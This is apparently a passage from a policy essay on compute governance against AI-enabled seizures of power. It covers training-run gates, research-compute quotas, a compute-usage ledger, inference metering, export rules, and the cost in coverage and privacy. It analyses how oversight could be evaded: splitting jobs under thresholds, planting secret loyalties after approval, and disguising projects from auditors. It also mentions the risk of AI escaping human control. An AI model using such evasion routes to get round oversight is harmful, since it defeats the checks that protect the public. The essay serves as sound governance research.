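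That guess roughly fits the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI uses, which predates 2026. There are signs that the rate has since risen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Larger runs also reduce loss, so the figure does not isolate the effect of better methods, and scores on capability tests have not accelerated as much.

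At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 3 x 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall below a fixed gate of 10^26 in a year. If the rate were tenfold, it would take about six months. Until then, nobody could get the ability without the keyholders' consent. Afterwards, whoever had the best training methods could get it first. Those methods are secret, so a company could use them to build a lead without ever training above the gate.

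Training a larger model does not guarantee a lead. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet the model was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for rules on large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI's list already had 33 models above that threshold a year and a half ago. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His objection is stronger against a gate than against a reporting rule, because a start-up can file a report in a week but might wait months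 for several keyholders to approve a training run.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that companies compare their pretraining loss, rather than compute, and use it to set shared safety standards. Loss reflects better methods as well as larger runs, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin, so keyholders could check it partway through. But it doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. 机器之心 adds Kaplan's point that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for loss.

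### The lead that an approved run creates

Developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's December disclosure included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. On its capability index they scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. So Anthropic had a stronger model in September than any its customers could use in early December, and it now uses the November model internally.

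Anthropic's public models gained 4.7 points between June and August, so the 6.9-point difference between 186.3 and 179.4 is about three months of progress at that pace. The best open-weight models trail the public frontier by roughly three months or more, so an opposition party running its own copy of one could easily be half a year behind an executive inside Anthropic.

If those runs had needed approval, the keyholders would have given the company this lead by signing. They could also prolong it by approving one developer's run and then refusing everyone else's. The first developer would keep its advantage until its rivals found a way to match it below the threshold. A government that controlled enough of the keys could do this deliberately for a friendly company.

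Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after finishing a model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Evaluators could test the model in the meantime. The delay would slow AI research, but an executive could still use the model for hacking or political strategy from the first day. Independent evaluators would have a better chance of noticing such uses if they had access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give them.

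Keyholders could go further and approve a run only if several independent organizations get the finished model at the same time as the company's own staff. Forethought recommends this kind of sharing for the same reason. Without such a condition, a training gate controls who may create a lead but not how long they keep it private.

### Research without a large run

AI companies spend a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training method before they commit to a long run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the research half could do 10^26 FLOP in 33 hours and about 270 times that amount in a year. A gate at 10^26 FLOP would cover none of this work if OpenAI kept each job below that threshold.

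AI systems that took over the research could plan experiments and read the results around the clock. A company could then pull ahead through better methods, without any single computation large enough to need approval. *My picture of the present in AI* puts this some way off. It estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still need compute.

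Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, which suggests that AI's share of this work is growing quickly. Outsiders have little means of checking this. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the question with extensive access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

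A gate might slow this kind of progress a little. Some improvements are useful only in large runs, so researchers limited to small experiments could miss them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks this probably slows AI-driven progress only a little. An experiment at 10^25 FLOP would also be well below a 10^26 gate.

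The company still has to do a training run to turn better methods into a better model. If that run is above the threshold, the keyholders decide whether it goes ahead. By then, though, the company may need much less compute than its rivals for the same result, and it can choose to keep the run below the threshold.

### Making companies serve outsiders

A rule on total compute would reach the experiments that a gate misses. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that American companies should have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers. About 25 per cent would go to safety research, with the code and results published by default, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with access like that of trusted employees would check that the compute reported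 as serving outside customers was used for that. Anthropic already shares some figures on how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Limiting the share of compute used for research is a sensible way to slow AI progress, because a chip that is answering customers' requests is not running experiments. For a company like OpenAI in 2025, which used about half its compute for research, a 5 per cent limit would cut research compute tenfold. The rule has no FLOP threshold that better methods could undermine, and companies would keep earning money. The same percentages would apply to every company, so officials would have less room to favour one over another than keyholders with a veto would.

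Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI. Otherwise an outside firm could pose as a customer, use the model to produce training text and pass it back. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company could stockpile such data before the rule took effect, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to make inference cheaper. Growth in compute would also weaken the rule. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and growth at that pace would offset a tenfold cut in about 20 months.

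Even 5 per cent of 1.7 million chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. The quota limits a company's total research, while a training gate covers individual large runs, so the two could work together.

Who the customers are matters a great deal if the danger is a coup, but hardly at all for AI Futures Project's main concern, that AI systems might escape human control. An interior ministry, an army, a ruling party's campaign office and a firm owned by the chief executive's brother are all outside customers, so the compute they use would count towards the company's quota. A company struggling to reach 70 per cent would have a reason to welcome a large government contract. Seventy per cent of OpenAI's 2025 compute is 1.19 million chips. A customer who bought 1 per cent of that would have the use of 11,900 chips, slightly more than the whole fleet in the earlier example, and screening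 the messages of 50 million people took only about 190.

The proposal does not specify which model customers get. A company could sell access to last year's model and keep its newest for the remaining 30 per cent of its chips. The AI Futures Project's alternative rule would help more. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them. But executives could still use a new model for anything that auditors did not count as AI research.

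### The routes a gate narrows

A training gate would most hinder plotters who need to get far ahead of everyone else, whether to build a secret army, dominate the economy or hack well-defended weapons. Keyholders could make all three harder by refusing the leading developer's next run or by approving its rivals' runs at the same time. This would require a compute threshold nearer 10^25 than 10^26 that counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

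A training gate in only one country would be effective only briefly. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would catch up in about a year. Meanwhile, someone in another country who wanted to seize power could train any model the first country had refused to allow.

Backsliding and a coup through a shared AI adviser don't require this kind of lead, so a gate does little to prevent them. It also doesn't stop someone from fine-tuning narrow secret loyalties into a model after the keyholders have approved it.

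Robots that obey one person are a harder case. Once an army has bought them, refusing new training runs doesn't change whom they obey. Before then, a gate could delay them, and a legislature could use that time to decide whose orders they must refuse.

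## Can a meter tell a suspicious inference deployment from ordinary service?

Mass surveillance, large-scale hacking and much of democratic backsliding can run on finished models, so someone worried about a coup might want to meter inference as well as gate training. Compute providers already meter how much compute their customers use in order to bill them, but it is much harder to work out from those measurements what the compute is for.

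### One linked job, or many separate ones

In a frontier training run, thousands of chips adjust the same set of weights. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can start, so slow links between them leave most of the chips idle. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the high-speed cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second. AI agents that only send out text could manage with 100 kilobytes a second, 4 million times less. Cutting the fast links would therefore halt most large training runs but leave most inference running.

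Inference needs fast links only among the chips that together hold one set of weights, which may mean five servers for the largest open-weight models and a single chip for a small one. Separate groups of chips don't need to exchange data, because the model processes each person's messages independently. The same total amount of inference can be done in one building or spread across fifty, so a limit on each job or cluster of chips doesn't limit the total.

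A limit on compute per job would also restrict the wrong uses. In the earlier examples, reading a day of one person's messages took about 10^14 FLOP, while one attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took about 150,000 times as much. A limit low enough to cover that reading would also cover any exchange of more than about 375 words with a model of 100 billion active parameters.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, write that the compute used for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. They want compute providers to estimate both the rate of use and the cumulative total, since one provider's total can miss what the same customer uses elsewhere.

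### An export limit that left inference strong

American regulators have already run into this difference. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, which is what training needs. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the new rule replaced link speed with performance density, meaning processing power relative to chip size. Neither version limited how fast a chip could read its own memory.

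Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within these limits. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes to the H100's 80) and reads it about a fifth faster.

When a model writes text, memory speed matters most, because the chip has to read all the active weights for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With 10 billion active parameters at one byte each, an H20 can read the weights up to 400 times a second and an H100 about 335 times. When a model reads long documents, arithmetic speed matters most, because the chip can process many tokens each time it goes through the weights. Based on arithmetic speed, screening messages would take six or seven times as many H20s as H100s. The limits therefore hampered training and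 bulk reading, but did little to slow a chatbot or a propaganda account once it had started to write.

In April 2025 the US government halted H20 sales. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, so officials had now added the measure that matters for generating text. They cleared the H20 again three months later, and later that year the government approved sales of a stronger chip, the H200. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) attached conditions that concern the users more than the chip. Buyers had to screen out unauthorized remote users, and applicants had to list remote users in China and several other countries.

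Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation to China in the third quarter of 2026, but it has stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

In November, BIS (2026) announced its newest rule, a capacity limit meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work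 over digital links count as one.

This rule covers inference as fully as training because it is based on how many chips are available, regardless of what they compute. It took four years of revisions to reach this form. It works only because BIS already knows which customers it distrusts, whereas a would-be autocrat may lead the government that writes the rule.

### What each trigger would catch

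In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recommends hard caps of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast an AI system runs and 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output. Developers would have to report models that exceeded 10^18 FLOP/s or 10^25 FLOP. Chips could enforce the limits by running only a licensed amount of inference, after which the user would need new permission.

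Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, so the cap applies to a single system of connected models working extremely fast. Reaching it would take 100,000 H100s running at full speed. The table applies the reporting line and the size set in the new American rule to the examples from earlier sections. It assumes 30 per cent use of the chips, except for the training fleet, which runs at full speed.

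| Deployment | Average FLOP/s | H100s | Above 10^18 FLOP/s? | Above 760 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 50 million people, small model | 5.8 x 10^16 | 190 | No | No |
| Screening 50 million people, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 x 10^17 | 710 | No | No |
| 10,000 simultaneous attacks like AISI's test | 2.6 x 10^18 | 8,700 | Yes | Yes |
| Screening 1.4 billion people, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 x 10^18 | 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
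| The fleet from a 10^26 FLOP training run, running copies | 1.2 x 10^19 | 11,600 | Yes | Yes |

None of these would reach Aguirre's cap, and the reporting line works only if all copies of a model are counted together. Counted separately, even the hacking agents would each reach only about a four-thousandth of that line. Both triggers would catch the largest deployments but miss a medium-sized country reading all its citizens' messages. Aguirre also concedes that, as hardware gets faster, fixed limits would apply to smaller and smaller clusters.

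A trigger based on cumulative use would add up each customer's consumption over months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version that Egan and Heim suggested, in which compute providers track chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at customers' data or code. This would suit surveillance because the work is steady, but screening 50 million people with the small model would take only 1.5 x 10^23 FLOP a month. If coding agents use as much compute as the hacking agents assumed earlier, a software company running about 220 of them around the clock would use the same amount, so the meter would give the same reading for both.

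The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a partial precedent for counting by customer. It let exporters ship up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year to any one recipient under lighter requirements, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. This allowance counted chips shipped, not chip-hours used, and the November 2026 rule rescinded most of the regime it belonged to.

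Cluster size is the easiest trigger to check, because inspectors can count chips. The revoked American executive order used a size trigger, but Ansari notes that it required reporting only for clusters that also had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. That condition makes sense for finding training runs, but it would exempt much inference. Without it, a size trigger would cover all large server farms, most of which serve ordinary customers.

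The remaining option is to meter a developer's internal inference, which would cover a chief executive who uses the company's own chips and is therefore nobody's customer. But 190 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.01 per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million in 2025. A trigger on the company's total internal inference would detect a large shift of chips away from customers but miss a small private project. Finding such a project would require a record of each job and who started it.

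### Dean and Larsen's ledger

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a record of this kind to show how outsiders could verify that AI companies were slowing down their research.

Each company would first log all its computing in chip-hours, with one entry per workload. Each entry would be classed as research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. It would record the type of chip, the time and the user, which for inference means the access key or login behind the request. Inference entries would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. They would include the transcript unless the customer had a contract under which the company keeps no data. Research entries would record the code and datasets, which agent started the job and which further jobs it started. Internal inference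 entries would link to any research jobs that the inference launched.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the workloads with a mixture of AI and human judgement. A workload would count as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable. This includes experiments on better algorithms, generating training data, training stronger models and any internal inference that helps with these, as well as work that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

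In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute. Another 2 per cent serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. Under a slowdown, that total would fall to 20 per cent and customers would get 51 per cent. The table gives the full split without a slowdown and adds where a plotter's work would probably appear.

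| Category | Share | Political misuse that would fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | A ministry screening messages; a party's propaganda |
| Serving customers, output later used in training | 2% | The same |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | None |
| Capabilities research | 64% | Training a hidden loyalty into the next model |
| Other research | 4% | An executive's private strategy work |
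| Idle | 7% | None |

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates between chips and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would publish any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want false statements in the report to carry legal consequences. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53 and move to something stricter, such as financial disclosures.

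Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe extra auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then. That error is probably small enough to tell whether capabilities research takes 66 per cent or 20 per cent. But if the error is a share of the company's total compute, 6 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 chips would be about 100,000, almost nine times the fleet in the table of triggers.

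The random sample might do more against a small conspiracy. If 4 per cent of 1.7 million chips went to other research, that would be 68,000 chips. A 190-chip project filed in that category would have about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in any one report and nearly 90 per cent over a year of fortnightly reports. But the company would write the description, and an auditor looking for hidden AI research would pay little attention to a project called "policy analysis". Dean and Larsen list deception by executives, and conspiracies unknown to the leadership, among the risks that remain after publication.

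The scheme's categories are also poorly suited to detecting a coup. It classifies work by its contribution to AI progress, so an interior ministry's surveillance counts as serving customers, the category that a slowdown is meant to enlarge. Similar proposals have the same bias. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would move compute from dangerous automated research towards inference and new applications. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's internal research compute. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would look first at the jobs that use the most compute, which suits training runs but would miss inference split into small jobs.

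Still, the log would contain much of what an investigator of political misuse would need, such as who ran a job, on which model, and in many cases the full transcript. An auditor could search the same records for such misuse, but somebody would have to read what customers and employees had asked the model, which is far more intrusive than checking totals.

### What power, network and usage signals reveal

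An outsider without the developer's logs has to infer the type of work from the hardware. Heim and colleagues describe what compute providers can already observe. Billing records show the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Providers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines across a cluster, and some record how heavily each chip and its memory are used. They do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

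A frontier training run should stand out in these measurements. Heim and colleagues expected one in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips communicating in regular patterns and little traffic to the internet. A public chatbot would normally look different, since its load rises and falls over its customers' day and it constantly exchanges small messages over the internet.

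The best-known accuracy figure comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers have reached similar accuracy on other kinds of large computing job, sometimes from power draw alone.

Heim and colleagues give three reasons for caution about the 95 per cent accuracy figure. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and they tested few hardware set-ups. A 5 per cent error rate may also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Ansari's hardware paper adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against someone trying to mislead them, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training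 from power use.

Power readings are particularly ambiguous at modest scale. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The 190 chips that could screen 50 million people would draw about 240 kilowatts. Scientific simulations can draw similar amounts of power.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind could detect that a cluster was doing inference but not whether the model was reading customer complaints or dissidents' messages, because the same model does the same arithmetic on both. Ansari suggests a signal that could reveal a little more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and logs of the active parts could separate coding from general conversation. But none of the four large providers in Ansari's September 2026 study offers such logs to customers, and knowing that a model was writing code would not distinguish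 an attacker from a software company.

### Why training and inference may come to look alike

The line between training and inference is also blurring. Reinforcement learning has a model generate many attempts and then adjusts its weights based on the results, so much of the computation in this stage of training is inference. Ord leaves open whether developers will use most of their new inference compute to serve customers or to train models. Dean and Larsen therefore ask where each output goes, which a power meter cannot show.

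Inference is changing too. Long chains of thought and agents that work for hours create heavier, longer jobs than short chatbot replies do. Bulk reading of stored documents doesn't rise and fall with daily customer demand. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the traffic between chips per request, so, as Ansari notes, the most advanced inference increasingly resembles the routine kind. Meanwhile, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. A meter set to today's pattern of dangerous use would go out of date as methods improve, just as a fixed training threshold does.

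Engineers are working on stronger proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, namely taps on network cables and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work. An inspector could rerun samples of a declared job on trusted machines and compare the results. Many of the technical parts do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. The report covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, so the 190-chip deployment would be out of scope.

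The field has since moved from plans to pilots. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the failures. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove, among other things, that a set of chips is doing only inference. A government using its chips only to run a surveillance system could truthfully prove this too.

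### Twenty mechanisms and the state that runs its own chips

Ansari's September study is the broadest survey of tools for governing inference. It rates twenty mechanisms: six monitor use, seven verify claims and seven enforce limits. Fifteen already have commercial components in use at one or more major providers, including token counts for each request, customer identification, rate limits, output filters and customer suspension procedures. Two more, including the logs of active model parts, could be ready in two to three years. Two need substantial research, and one, metering the energy each request uses, is speculative.

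"Deployable" means only that a provider sells or runs the component. Ansari separately rated each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles (the developer, the organization that runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it). Ansari rated thirteen mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources and three adequate against a user with a state's resources. None was rated adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and seventeen were rated inadequate.

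This is because nearly all the mechanisms belong to a company that serves the model to others, and a state with its own chips has no such company. The three with partial ratings are proof from secure hardware that a particular model is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits looks too high. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a police force could read every message in a medium-sized country with a few hundred chips of its own.

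A second person checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, both of which Ansari counts as deployable, and using those ratings would reduce the number of deployable items from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, but seven items are too few for either figure to mean much. The second rater did not check the ratings against adversaries, so those are one person's judgement. However, the main conclusion about states depends more on who owns the chips than on fine distinctions between ratings.

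For chips outside any commercial platform, Ansari's April paper considers meters built into the chip that count its operations. One design would add thousands of small security blocks, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power, but its makers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the readings. No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the meters. Older chips would remain in use throughout that time.

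## What would metering large inference deployments cost in coverage and intrusion?

Even with a reliable meter, someone would have to decide how large a deployment must be before the rule applies. A high cut-off would miss deployments that a would-be autocrat could use, and lowering it to catch them would also cover thousands of organisations that have done nothing wrong.

### How many organisations would a rule cover?

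Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. With a six-month delay, the estimate falls to 12 million. In September, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 1.7 million of this, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates for these five leading developers total 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million, but DeepMind's figure alone could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

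The other 10 million probably serve smaller language-model companies, users of open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and recommendations. Large models select what Instagram users see, for instance, and outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's chips ran recommendation models in mid-2025. A police force would use far fewer chips than Instagram's feed, so a rule based on the number of chips could cover the feed without covering the police.

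If the five developers split their compute evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, they used about 3 million chips for inference. Nobody publishes the split for the remaining 10 million, but if half to four-fifths ran inference, the world total for inference was between 8 and 11 million. Owners can switch chips from training to inference overnight, so a rule based on capacity would have to count every chip.

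There is also no public list of organisations by the number of chips they use, so any count depends on an assumption about how unevenly chips are spread among them. Company and city sizes often follow a pattern in which halving a size threshold doubles the number above it. The table is based on the assumption that organisations outside the top five follow this pattern, from a single eight-chip server up to 600,000 chips.

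| Cut-off, in H100s | Where the figure comes from | Organisations covered | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cluster size in the revoked American order | 12 | 48% |
| 11,600 | The fleet that does 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 80 | 60% |
| 1,700 | Yearly allowance in the January 2025 export rule | 520 | 71% |
| 760 | The November 2026 export rule | 1,200 | 75% |
| 190 | Screening 50 million people's messages | 4,600 | 83% |

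The counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and they describe the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so each fixed cut-off may now cover about three times as many organisations. Sastry and colleagues raise the same concern about identity checks, which might start with a few very large organisations and end up covering much of the AI industry.

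A cut-off low enough to include the surveillance deployment would cover thousands of organisations, nearly all of them ordinary businesses, universities and public bodies. The deployment needs only 24 eight-chip servers, or eight servers with chips three times as fast. The American yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s, nine times what the screening needs, was for quantities that, in Faegre Drinker's summary, "do not present significant national security risks". Even if a legislature set the cut-off at 190 chips, a ministry could avoid it by splitting the work between two contractors with 95 chips each.

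Metering by owner instead of by user would cover most of the world's AI compute with five companies' records, but it would miss enough for 30,000 deployments the size of the surveillance example. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent comes to nearly 6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then.

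### False alarms

Suppose a rule covers 100,000 deployments, 10 of them illegitimate. That is close to the maximum at the lowest cut-off, since 16 million chips divide into 84,000 groups of 190. A test catches 95 per cent of the illegitimate deployments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

0.95 x 10 = 9.5 correct flags

0.01 x 99,990 = about 1,000 false alarms

Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. If each flag took two days to investigate, the flags from a single round of testing would occupy nine investigators for a year.

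No such test exists, and a real one would probably do worse. The best classifiers mentioned earlier were 95 per cent accurate at recognising kinds of AI model, which is much easier than recognising what a model is being used for. If the test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of legitimate deployments, there would be 5,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 530 would be correct.

A larger share of flags is correct when the rule covers fewer deployments. With an estimated 4,600 organisations and still 10 offenders, the original test would raise 46 false alarms, and about one flag in six would be correct.

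A flag can prompt a further check without being an accusation, so cutting 100,000 cases to 1,000 is useful if that check is easy to run. A second test with the same error rates would leave about nine correct flags and ten false ones, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Rechecking the same power readings would mostly repeat the first test's errors. Better evidence would have to come from the customer's identity or the text of the prompts, so the weakness of easily collected signals pushes investigators towards intrusive ones.

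Frontier training runs don't have this problem because there are only about 20 a year. The same test would raise one false alarm every five years, and keyholders could read every application.

### What each kind of monitoring reveals

| What the regulator sees | What it reveals | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | The size of the operation and roughly what it costs | Who is behind it, and why |
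| The customer's identity | Names, owners, addresses and payment details | What the chips are doing |
| The type of job | Training or inference, and how steadily the job runs | Whose text the model is reading |
| Prompts and outputs | Whatever customers, patients or citizens wrote | Sometimes what the user does with the results |

Totals are the least intrusive, and a customer can hardly falsify them because the bill is based on them. They are still commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues point out that compute figures would help a competitor or a rival state estimate the cost of copying a model. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use publicly. The 190 chips in the surveillance example would draw about half that much power.

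Cloud providers already hold a lot of information about their customers' identities. Heim and colleagues list tax identifiers, government identity documents, IP addresses and cookies from sites that users visited earlier. Customers can fake much of this. Banks handle the same problem with "enhanced due diligence" on risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the person who really owns a company. Such checks are practical for a few dozen buyers of frontier-scale compute but expensive for thousands.

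In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer. According to Heim and colleagues, a presidential advisory committee had already criticised checks this broad because they would do little against cyberattacks, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from the AI policy archive AGORA, still described the rule as not enacted.

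The November 2026 export rule applies a narrower test, based on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Providers may have to trace ownership through several companies, but they don't have to know what the customer is doing. Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

Neither rule would help much against a president or general seeking power at home, because both are aimed at foreign actors. Heim and colleagues want to extend identity checks to domestic developers of frontier AI, but that still would not cover a police force running a small open-weight model.

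Detailed measurements from individual machines can reveal something about the data being processed as well as the type of job. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and investigating only when the measurements don't match the declaration. An interior ministry could truthfully declare "text classification" and avoid investigation, whatever it used the results for.

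Only the content would show that the text came from dissidents, and cloud providers generally don't look at customers' content unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or they need to fix a fault. To check the surveillance example properly, an inspector might also have to read some of the 50 million people's messages, which would intrude on their privacy further. Cryptographic tools can confirm some facts about a job without exposing its content, but they can't confirm the user's political purpose.

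Dean and Larsen's ledger would omit the transcripts of customers whose contracts bar the company from keeping their prompts. If a metering rule respected such contracts, any plotter could ask for one. If it banned them, hospitals, law firms and newspapers would lose a protection they have good reasons to want, and their confidential material would accumulate in a store that hackers and governments would want to access. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring the provider to keep transcripts only briefly and open them only with a court order, but the store would still exist.

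Military and intelligence agencies would object most strongly. Sastry and colleagues expect government data centres, especially military ones, to be particularly sensitive about disclosure. Lawmakers would probably exempt them, because an enemy could infer an army's plans from a list of the jobs on its chips. But an army whose AI answers to one person is among the main dangers metering would be meant to detect. A national security exemption would cover that army, and whoever invoked it might be planning a coup. A legislature could put a few security-cleared members or judges in charge of inspecting such sites, though they would depend on the army to let them in.

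### Legal limits

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, and whether collecting the information would violate privacy or trade secrets. They suggest that monitoring tools on chips should collect very little, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never the training data. That would work well for a training gate, but an inspector of inference would learn only which model was running.

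American courts have not settled how much help the government can require. In 2016 the FBI insisted that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple challenged its legal right to demand this. Before the court heard the case, the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance to compulsory monitoring on chips, even when the information collected is not private, but they note that the largest AI companies have been willing to share safety information voluntarily.

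The legal basis also shapes who can be monitored. The Commerce Department's identity rule relied on emergency powers over international commerce, which probably explains why it covered only foreign customers. The revoked order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large clusters. Neither law was written to monitor how American customers use AI, so a domestic metering rule would probably need new legislation.

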